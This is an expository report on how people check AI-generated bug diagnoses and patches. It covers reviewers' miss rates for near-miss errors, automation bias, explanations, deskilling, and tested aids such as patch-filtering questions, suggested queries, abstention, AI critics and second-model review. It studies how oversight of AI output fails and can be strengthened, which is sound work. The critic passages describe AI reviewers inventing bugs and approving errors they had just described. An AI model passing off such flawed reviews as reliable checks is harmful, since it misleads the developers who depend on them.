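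WBUR (2011) reported a similar effect in radiologists. Wolfe and colleagues mixed 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into the radiologists' everyday work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe warned against taking the 30% as a measure of their normal performance. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because in the single sitting the radiologists knew they were being tested.

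How often each kind of target appears matters too. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wrong diagnoses could also be fairly common overall while each kind is rare. If 10% of an AI's diagnoses were wrong, a reviewer might still see only one a year that blamed a small connection pool when the cause was a slow query.

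### Why a more accurate AI may not reduce accepted errors

Reviewers may miss a larger share of a better AI's errors because those errors are rarer. Suppose one AI is right 60% of the time and reviewers accept 20% of its wrong answers, while a better one is right 90% of the time but reviewers accept 76% of its wrong answers. The 76% is the share of wrong patches that people accepted in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

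| AI accuracy | Miss rate | Errors caught per 100 answers | Errors accepted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 32 | 8 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 76% | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The better AI gives 30 more right answers per 100, which is a large benefit, but reviewers accept almost as many wrong ones as before. Its error rate is a quarter of the other AI's, so reviewers accept fewer errors in total only if the share they miss rises less than fourfold, which here means that share stays below 80%.

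Reviewers would have trouble noticing the change, because they know only about the errors they catch. In the bottom row they catch 2.4 errors per 100 answers, so they might conclude that the AI is wrong 2.4% of the time when the true figure is 10%. A reviewer who used that estimate to decide how much to check would check too little and catch even fewer errors.

Obvious errors make reviewers trust an AI less. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect. An AI that sometimes gives absurd answers may therefore get less trust than it deserves, and one whose wrong answers are all nearly right could get too much.

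The miss rate can also rise when reviewers' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a weaker AI gives 30 absurd answers and 10 near misses per 100, and a better one gives only the 10 near misses. If reviewers accept 5% of absurd answers and 76% of near misses, they accept 9.1 of the weaker AI's 40 errors and 7.6 of the better one's 10. The miss rate rises from 23% to 76%, and a company seeing this rise might wrongly blame complacency.

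These miss rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured how developers' miss rate changes as an AI's diagnoses become more accurate, and the benchmarks don't show whether near misses make up a larger share of better models' errors.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a reviewer notice a weak argument or make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They had advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and some also saw explanations of it.

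People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out the gains when it was right.

Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone could identify fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have raised their score, even an uninformative explanation. Similarly, a developer who is much less accurate than the AI at diagnosing a particular kind of failure might do best on average by accepting every answer, but would then not be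 providing any oversight.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance, meaning agreement with an AI that is wrong, when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped, for example, when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to follow.

This probably explains why the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not help. In the two review tasks, the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, but a person still had to read the whole review to check the answer. In a small pilot study, people relied more on wrong advice when the AI highlighted only the words that supported its answer than when it also highlighted those that supported the opposite answer. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone could read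 a highlighted first sentence and overlook a negative ending.

Debugging explanations differ in how easily a developer can check them. "The pool is exhausted because of heavy load" sounds reasonable but leaves all the checking to the developer. If the explanation also gave the number of requests per second before and after the timeouts began, the developer could see in seconds that the load had not changed. That would make it only slightly longer, so length is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

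### Explanations in software work

Three experiments published in 2026 examined how developers respond to AI explanations and fixes, but none measured how often developers accept wrong ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience judged nine real code changes. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change and gave different amounts of explanation.

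| What reviewers saw | Decisions that followed the AI | Trust, out of 5 | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed notes on the code | 77% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Compared with a bare recommendation, adding reasons significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and the fullest explanations significantly increased trust. The other differences, including those in time, could be due to chance. People followed the AI 89% of the time when it gave shorter explanations and 77% when it gave the fullest ones. If that drop is real, people followed the AI less often when they trusted it most, and a company that measured only trust would misjudge how much its reviewers relied on the tool.

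Gao and colleagues suggest that more detailed explanations give reviewers more to object to. Every comment that questioned the AI's reasoning came from a reviewer who saw the most detailed explanations. One of these reviewers thought the AI's argument contradicted its advice to reject a change, and accepted the change. The AI's recommendations always matched the project's decisions, so this reviewer was wrong by the experiment's standard, and the experiment can't show whether the extra scrutiny would catch errors. A mistake in the random assignment also paired some changes with some types of explanation too often, so the changes may account for part of the differences between explanation types.

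In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked each of 103 people to repair a short Python program after reading either Python's own error message or a version rewritten by a small language model. Some rewritten messages were brief and practical, and others explained the cause at more length. Participants found the brief ones clearer and less demanding than Python's own, but neither style led to a statistically significant improvement in repairs or repair time.

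That result is weaker evidence against the rewritten messages than it seems. The published percentages work out to 21 of 35 people (60%) fixing the program with the standard message and 49 of 68 (72%) with a rewritten one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +31 percentage points, so the rewritten messages could help a lot or not at all.

Much of the apparent gain came from one program, where Python's standard message pointed to the wrong line. With that message, 3 of 9 people fixed the program, while 11 of 17 did with a rewritten message that identified the right line. For the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the standard messages and 75% with the rewritten ones. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but the pattern is consistent with people benefiting more from the correct location than from the clearer wording.

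Clear writing can also affect which fix people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and analysed 93 of their responses. Participants compared two patches for each of four real security flaws. Both patches passed the tests and a manual review, and both came from AI models, though participants did not know this.

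Participants gave security as a reason for 45% of their choices and ease of understanding for 36%. When asked directly, 86% said readability had influenced them and 82% said code comments had. An AI can also write readable code and helpful comments for a wrong patch, so these qualities are weak evidence that a patch is right. They are still valuable because they make a patch easier to check.

The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their answers, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. That assumption did no harm in this experiment, where both patches worked, but in the earlier patch experiments the wrong patches had also passed the tests.

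After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and an AI the other. Participants switched to the other patch 17% of the time when told that an AI had written their choice, and 6% of the time when told that a person had. The whole difference came from students, while professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way. Labeling code as AI-written may therefore make some people more wary, but that wariness doesn't help them tell a right patch from a wrong one.

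### Deliberate choices and lapses of attention

Reviewers may accept wrong explanations because checking isn't worth the effort to them, as in the formal model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi. Or they may intend to check properly but lose concentration or settle on the AI's answer too early. Better incentives should help reviewers who choose not to check, but may do little for those who think they are checking.

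Some evidence favours the first account. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies, overreliance changed with task difficulty and with the money people could earn, as it should if they were weighing effort against benefit. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how reliable a system is and rely on their earlier judgement, weighing the effort of gathering information against its usefulness. This is a proposed explanation, though, and the study's participants had only one task.

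Research on rare targets supports the second account more. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they avoid many misses if they can correct their last response. People who correct an answer a moment later probably hadn't decided that the target wasn't worth finding.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity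 on accuracy.

This is good evidence that inattention matters, but it doesn't rule out that participants chose not to concentrate. They reported their own mind wandering, and the researchers did not control when it happened. Someone paid £12 for a long, dull online task might reasonably decide not to give it their full attention.

Zhang and colleagues' participants recognised only 24% of the wrong patches despite a real effort to check, so neither account fits them very well. They seem to have lacked either the knowledge or the right test to find the errors. An experiment on AI diagnoses would have to separate this third possibility from the other two.

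| Why developers accept a wrong diagnosis | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Checking is not worth their effort | They check more when a caught error earns a larger bonus or a check becomes cheaper, and they know which answers they left unchecked |
| Their attention lapses | They miss more when tired, bored or busy, a bonus helps less, and they feel sure of answers they barely examined |
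| They cannot tell that it is wrong | They look at the evidence that should settle the matter and still accept the diagnosis |

Researchers could give developers a mix of correct diagnoses and planted ones that are nearly right but wrong, and separately vary the error rate, the bonus and the effort required to check. They would also need to record which files and measurements each developer opened. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a developer who never looked at the query times from one who looked but misunderstood them.

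The way Iannone and colleagues screened responses shows why such records matter. They asked eight simple questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method. Of the 119 responses they had permission to use, they discarded 26 because the participant got at least five answers wrong. Those participants evidently had not read the code closely, but the questions couldn't show why. Some of the students may have wanted only the course points they earned for taking part. Discarding their responses also removed the inattentive reviewers whom a study of missed errors would most need to include.

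### Fewer chances to learn debugging

If reviewers accept wrong diagnoses because they lack knowledge, the problem could grow as developers do less of the work themselves. In a randomised experiment on this, published in January 2026, Anthropic gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task that used an unfamiliar programming library and let half of them use AI. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that those with AI were only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant.

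In a quiz about the library afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The engineers without AI had to deal with their own errors while they worked, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

Engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better on the quiz than those who only had it write code. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who were keener to learn may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after a single task, so it doesn't show what happens over years of work. Engineers who keep using a library may catch up.

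In the patch experiments, more experienced participants were not clearly better at recognising or resisting wrong patches, so a less experienced generation of reviewers might do no worse without these lessons. However, those experiments measured general programming experience and mostly used code new to the participants. The quiz measured knowledge of the specific library the engineers had just used. That kind of knowledge, like a reviewer's familiarity with the code, is probably more useful against near misses.

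Companies may therefore lose, without noticing, some of their ability to check AI diagnoses. A junior developer who closes twice as many bugs with AI immediately looks more productive, while any gap in their knowledge would appear only when they had to review a difficult fix years later. Catalini and colleagues predicted a shortage of good checkers for similar reasons. The experiment supports the argument's first step, that people learn less when AI does the work, but it did not test whether they become worse reviewers.

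### How far the results apply to code

Miss rates from aviation and radiology are poor estimates for code review, even if the causes are similar. Pilots and radiologists often have to decide from what is in front of them, and a pilot may have only seconds. A code reviewer can run the program, ask a colleague and return the next day. When a test gives a clear answer, even inattentive reviewers rarely accept an absurd diagnosis.

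Running the code helps less when an explanation is almost correct, because a fix based on it often passes the available tests, as the wrong patches did in the earlier experiments. Most reviewers' tests cover some of the program's behaviour but were not designed to distinguish the AI's explanation from other possible explanations.

In some ways a code reviewer's task is harder than a radiologist's. A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, and the tumour is somewhere in the image. The evidence against a wrong diagnosis of a bug is often missing from the pull request. If a slow query causes the problem and the change only enlarges the connection pool, the query appears nowhere in the change, and reviewers won't find it however carefully they read the changed lines.

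The medical research applies more directly to automatic code review. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. An AI reviewer that finds no problems in a change gives similar advice and leaves the human reviewer no claim to check. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviews became common while the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. Automation bias could have contributed, but so could the company's demand for twice as many pull requests.

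How soon developers learn of a mistake also depends on the kind of error. If they accept a broken fix, a test may fail within minutes and make them more careful with the next one. But they may not discover a near miss for months, if ever, like a radiologist who misses a small tumour.

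## Tested ways to catch a wrong diagnosis sooner

A near miss may go unnoticed for months, so developers need ways to expose it before the fix goes in. Researchers have tried tools that ask questions or suggest where to look, explanations built from particular evidence, and AI reviewers. They tested some on people looking for faults, and others only by scoring AI output on known bugs. The simplest measure is to choose a better check, which requires no new tool.

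### Checks that near misses fail

How much a developer can learn from a check depends on how often wrong diagnoses pass it. Suppose 60 of every 100 diagnoses from an AI tool are right, the other 40 are near misses, and the right ones always pass the check.

| Step | Near misses pass 80% of the time | Near misses pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses that pass | 60 | 60 |
| Near misses that pass | 40 × 0.8 = 32 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 |
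| All diagnoses that pass | 92 | 64 |
| Share of these that are right | 60 / 92 = 65% | 60 / 64 = 94% |

A developer who started 60% confident should therefore be only 65% confident after the weak check, but 94% confident after the strong one. About ten independent weak checks would match one strong check (0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11), but easy checks are seldom independent.

In the connection-pool example, finding all 20 connections in use was a weak check. A strong one would have been to measure how long each request holds its connection. If traffic had outgrown the pool, each request would still hold its connection for a tenth of a second, and more than 200 requests would arrive each second. Instead, the developer would find that each request holds its connection for a full second and that traffic is unchanged at 100 requests a second.

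If this measurement takes five minutes, the developer rejects the wrong diagnosis after 12 minutes instead of 47. With the other timings unchanged, a tool whose errors were all near misses like this one would break even at 45% accuracy instead of 76%. This saving depends on the service already recording these times, because otherwise somebody has to add the measurement and wait for the timeouts to happen again.

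The 80% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured how often near misses pass particular checks in real systems. But *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an ordinary test can be weak. The study examined AI-written fixes for 50 bugs, such as memory errors, that automatic tools had found at Google. Only about half of the fixes that passed a test reproducing the bug were correct.

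### Questions that separate rival fixes

When there are several candidate patches, software can find strong checks by comparing them. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* presents InPaFer, a tool that runs the failing test with each patch and records what the program does. It turns the differences into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain line should run, whether a variable has the right value, or whether a certain method needs changing. Each answer removes the patches that conflict with it.

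For one bug in a mathematics library, two wrong patches made the program run a line meant for lists with a single item. With the correct patch, which changed a different method, the program did not run that line. A developer who knew that the test used a longer list could reject both wrong patches by answering whether the line should run, without working out what either patch did.

Thirty students each worked on four bugs, with up to 30 minutes per bug. For two of the bugs, every patch provided was wrong.

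| Patches on offer | Fixed with no patches | Fixed with patches | Fixed with patches and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct (2 bugs) | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All wrong (2 bugs) | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Students who had both the patches and InPaFer's questions also took about a quarter less time on average than students who had only the patches or neither. The patches did the most harm on a bug that had 24 wrong patches, many of them meaningless. All ten students without patches fixed that bug, compared with five who had only the patches and nine who also had the questions. InPaFer also showed which lines the program ran with each patch, so the questions may not account for the whole improvement.

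InPaFer has to run every patch in advance, and a wrong answer to one of its questions could remove the correct patch. Students who noticed such a mistake had to reset all their answers. In a separate simulation with 85 bugs, InPaFer found no useful question for 20 of them, mostly because the patches were too similar. It also needs a failing test and several patches, whereas an AI assistant often gives only one explanation.

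### Suggested queries instead of suggested causes

A tool can also suggest evidence to look at and leave the diagnosis to the developer. *Revelio* (Dogga, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network to suggest *queries*, which are requests for particular measurements or log entries, based on a user's complaint and a system's logs. The team had studied 176 debugging records at a software company, where finding a root cause took an average of 8.5 hours and eight queries, even though 94% of the faults were of familiar kinds.

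In an experiment with Revelio, 20 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers each tried to diagnose six faults in an online shop, with 30 minutes per fault. For half of the faults, Revelio gave them five suggested queries. They found the right cause 60% of the time without Revelio and 90% with it. When they succeeded, they took about 14 minutes less with Revelio. This may understate the time saved, because the extra successes with Revelio probably include people who would otherwise have run out of time.

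The researchers told participants when a diagnosis was wrong and let them keep looking, so the experiment is good evidence that suggested queries help people find the right cause. It doesn't show whether the queries help people notice a wrong one. They might, because a query about connection times would turn up the evidence against the small-pool explanation even if the developer never doubted it. An unhelpful query also wastes little more than the time it takes to run.

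Revelio took substantial work to set up. Participants received a five-hour tutorial and an hour of practice, which also covered the shop and the other debugging tools. The researchers trained Revelio's network on faults they had inserted and on complaints from 800 paid users, and a company would have to retrain it whenever its logging tools changed. Revelio also covers only recurring kinds of fault. A current language model could probably suggest queries without this training, but the researchers did not test one.

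### Better evidence in explanations

Many developers will still want the AI to name a cause, so the information it has at that point matters. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) gave three inexpensive models 93 combinations of evidence, including the code, the failing test and the error message, about 12 small bugs. They scored each explanation from 0 to 6 on qualities such as identifying the problem, giving a clear chain of causes and suggesting a concrete next step.

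Evidence specific to the failure helped most. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received two pieces of evidence, its score was about 1.2 points higher if one of them was the code, and about 1.0 higher if one was the failing test. Including the function's written description lowered the score by about half a point, perhaps because a description of what code should do contains little information about why it failed.

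Porbeck and colleagues also conclude that too much context makes explanations vague, but their scores only partly support this. For two of the three models, all eight pieces of evidence together produced better explanations than any single piece, and three pieces usually worked better than two. The functions were short, so even all eight pieces gave the models little context. A developer who pastes in a week of logs might well get a vaguer answer, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

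The models then tried to fix the bugs. DeepSeek's fixes passed the failing test 89% of the time with the best-scoring quarter of its explanations from three pieces of evidence, 34% with the worst quarter, and 50% with no explanation. Easy bugs probably lead to both better explanations and more successful fixes, which would produce this pattern even if bad explanations did no harm. Across all explanations from two pieces of evidence, DeepSeek's success rate was 50%, the same as with no explanation. People rated some of the explanations but did not use them to debug.

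### Hypotheses with predictions and counterevidence

Developers can also require an AI system to include a way to test each explanation, like the hypotheses with test instructions that helped web programmers in 2020. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each hypothesis has to include a claim that evidence could disprove, supporting evidence, predictions, and either counterevidence or a statement that the search found none.

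Several AI agents, all using the same model, investigate separately with different methods. If the person who reported the incident suggested a cause, only one agent receives that suggestion and must look for evidence for and against it. The others receive only the symptoms.

In one incident, a truck briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit and stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter blamed the speed control. An agent working alone adopted this theory in all three of its hypotheses and missed the defect. In the new system, an agent that had not seen the theory found that the brief overspeed had switched off the truck's search for ground it could not drive on. But hiding the reporter's theory from every agent would have been a mistake, because in another incident only the agent that received the theory produced an explanation that both human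 experts considered fully correct.

Across 12 past incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, and the single agent's did in 8. The typical cost per incident rose from $0.94 to $8.69, about the price of five minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the two systems differed in too many ways to attribute any improvement to the predictions or the counterevidence.

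Two Volvo engineers who knew the real fixes also judged the hypotheses. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other in only four. Since they disagreed this much even knowing the answer, an engineer in the middle of an investigation will probably find it harder to judge whether an explanation is right. Seegers and colleagues did not test whether the system helped engineers find causes faster.

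### Confidence scores and abstention

A reliable confidence score would let developers save their long checks for doubtful answers. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. Current models' own scores are often uncalibrated. A prototype of *ARGUS* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in cloud software, asked the model how confident it was, and the scores were uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's stated confidence depends more on how firmly it has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right. That would make the score least useful for a near miss, where the model is firmly settled on a wrong cause.

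*ARGUS* replaced the model's score with a label set by a fixed rule, based on how many of the system's attempts to collect data succeeded and how many other sources it found. The rule is consistent, and an engineer can take a low label as a sign that the evidence is thin. A high label is less reassuring, because a diagnosis that is nearly right but still wrong also fits much of the evidence. Volvo's system also scores its hypotheses, and across all 12 incidents these scores had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings (0.02).

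A tool can also *abstain*, or give no answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 bugs reported by people at Google. One model read each bug report and predicted whether Google's repair agent could fix the bug. For the bugs it predicted the agent could fix, another model described what a correct fix should do and judged the agent's patches against that description.

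| Filter | Bugs left | Patches shown that fix the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip bugs the agent will probably fail to fix | 39 | 21% |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% |
| Also keep only the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% |
| Also keep only the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

Without a filter, a reviewer would see about eight wrong patches for each right one. Each wrong patch took an average of 10.3 minutes to check in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, the reviewer would waste about 81 minutes on wrong patches for each right one. The strictest filter cuts this to about 9 minutes.

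In exchange, developers get no help with most bugs. The agent could fix about 47 of the 174 bugs given 20 attempts at each, and the published rates imply that the first filter kept only about 17 of those. This may be a reasonable trade, since a developer loses little when a tool gives no answer for a bug they would have had to diagnose anyway.

The filters helped less when every patch had already passed a test that reproduced the bug. In that case, the strictest filter raised the share of correct patches only from 50% to between 62% and 65%. Filtering did slightly worse than the test alone on bugs in which two tasks interfere with each other's data. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that some patches for these bugs did remove the interference, but in a way that Google's developers would reject, for example by making tasks wait too long for each other. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5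 Pro, so newer models may judge patches better.

### AI critics

A *critic* is a model that looks for errors in work by a person or another model. OpenAI described an early one, CriticGPT, in June 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques by models with those by other paid reviewers.

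CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but seldom added any. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than reviewers without help.

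The paid reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, even though most of the code was short. The study is evidence that a critic can help reviewers catch more problems, but it doesn't report whether CriticGPT made them faster.

OpenAI's later reviewer deliberately reports fewer problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value of

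P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 5 minutes beyond the time spent checking it. If checking takes 10 minutes, a comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 23% chance of being right (15 / 65). If checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold is 69% (45 / 65). A critic should therefore be more cautious about claims that take longer to check, even if they are just as likely to be right.

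Letting the AI reviewer read the whole project and run code helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though a convincing false alarm can also lead a developer to change correct code. The reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

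In newer tests, results depended heavily on the choice of model. Farrag cites a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed computer-chip designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more detailed instructions can make models criticise correct code more, or defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations.

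Critics can also approve an error they have just described. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then reviewed their own work. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so copying a division unchanged can alter the result without causing an error message. The models caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour overall, but several correctly explained the difference in division and then concluded that the program still behaved the same. One model missed all of its own division errors, while the model that made the most caught every one.

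### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A team could ask a different model to check the diagnosis, but this helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes, and models often do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If wrong answers were random, two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time. Song (2026) reports an actual figure of about 60% in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

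*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on law questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because a diagnosis can be wrong in many more than three ways. But models seem to share mistakes in code too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote separate programs to the same specification, and a few recurring bugs caused the failures. A second model's agreement is therefore a check like those in the first table. If the second model agrees with every right diagnosis and 80% of near misses, its agreement raises a developer's confidence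 only from 60% to 65%.

Song tested whether reviews by two different models catch more errors than two reviews by the same model, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

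The reviewer's ability mattered a great deal in another experiment. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and revise each other's solutions without running them.

| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

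When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's solutions a lot, but using the pair cost $0.44 and took 112 seconds per problem, while Claude alone cost $0.23, took 86 seconds and did slightly better. For problems like these, a team with access to both models would do better to use the stronger one from the start than to have it correct the weaker one.

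### Which measures people have tried

Only two of these measures, the questions about patches and the suggested queries, have been shown in experiments to help people find or fix faults faster. Both experiments predate current AI assistants, and most or all of the participants were students or academic researchers.

| Measure | Evidence from people | Evidence from benchmarks or records |
|---|---|---|
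| Questions that eliminate patches | 30 students fixed bugs, with times | Simulation on 85 bugs |
| Suggested queries | 20 researchers diagnosed faults, with times | Tests of whether the right query was suggested |
| AI critics | Paid reviewers edited critiques, with no time saving reported | Planted bugs, and OpenAI's records of code changes |
| Abstention and filtering | Google developers judged some of the patches, without times | Known bugs at Google |
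| Predictions and counterevidence | Two engineers rated hypotheses | 12 past incidents |
| Evidence chosen for explanations | 12 people rated explanations | AI repairs of 12 bugs |
| Confidence scores, second models | None in these studies | Model tests only |

The table omits discriminating tests because no experiment has isolated their effect on people checking AI diagnoses. The calculation shows why they should help, and InPaFer's questions are one form of them. An experiment could give developers the same near miss with and without a suggested test, then record how long they took to reject it and how many accepted it.
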